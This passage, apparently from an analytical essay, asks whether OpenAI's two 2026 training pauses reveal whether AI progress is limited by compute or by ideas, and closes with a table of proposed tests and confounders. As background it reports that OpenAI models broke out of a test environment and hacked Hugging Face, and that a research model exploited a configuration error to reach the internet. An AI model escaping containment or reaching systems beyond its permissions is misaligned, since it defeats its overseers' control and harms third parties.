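OpenAI paused some of its largest training runs twice in 2026, which might seem to provide such a case. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company then stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for its model Astra, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. The second pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

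These pauses were too short to have a visible effect on OpenAI's models. If software efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, 11 days without any progress would leave it less than 4% lower than it would otherwise have been. That would lower a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by less than half a point, and the scores are uncertain by several points. Researchers could also have used the time to analyse old results or write code, then run the postponed experiments. A delayed release would not settle the question either, because stopping a final training run delays the model even if research continues normally.

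A longer pause of the same kind would still be hard to interpret, because OpenAI lost research labour as well as compute. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, which is much of what a research agent does. In September, it stopped both internal use of its frontier models and reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Its engineers also had to spend time on security. OpenAI writes that the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't separate the effect of idle chips from the effects of losing research agents and moving engineers to security work.

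Safety pauses also come at unusual times. They follow incidents with the most capable models, and these incidents are more likely when a lab is progressing quickly, so a slower pace afterwards could be a return to normal rather than an effect of the pause. A pause may also change a lab's rules permanently. OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026), so its work after the pause isn't fully comparable with its work before.

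After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time and restarted some sooner than others. It could still use its internal records to compare teams that regained their large experiments early with similar teams that regained them late but had the same access to AI agents. If the early teams found many more improvements that the company later adopted, that would be evidence that compute limits progress. But the order was far from random, because OpenAI first restarted the workloads it could secure most easily, and perhaps the most important ones.

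### Predictions and available evidence

The table brings together the proposed experiments, the unpublished figures and the natural experiments, with the main alternative explanation for each.

| Observation | Prediction if compute-bound | Prediction if idea-bound | Main confounder | Available now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial cell with low compute and strong AI assistance | Little better than with weak assistance | Close to the cell with high compute and strong assistance | Methods that help only small models | No published trial |
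| Experiment compute per researcher | Progress speeds up when it rises quickly | Progress changes little | Chips that run AI agents | Rough estimates for a few labs |
| Internal price of compute | Well above the rental price | Near or below the rental price | Demand from customers | Not public |
| Random tests of rejected ideas | They succeed about as often as chosen ideas | They rarely succeed | Small variations proposed by AI agents | Not public |
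| Transfer from small to large models | Rankings often change | Rankings mostly hold | Large tests only for methods that did well in small ones | A few published cases |
| Unexpected chip delivery or delay | The number of adopted improvements changes within months | It changes little | Hiring and experiments planned around the expected date | Some dates, but no research records |
| Training pause | Teams without large experiments find far fewer improvements | They find nearly as many | Loss of AI agents and engineers' time | Dates and general descriptions only |
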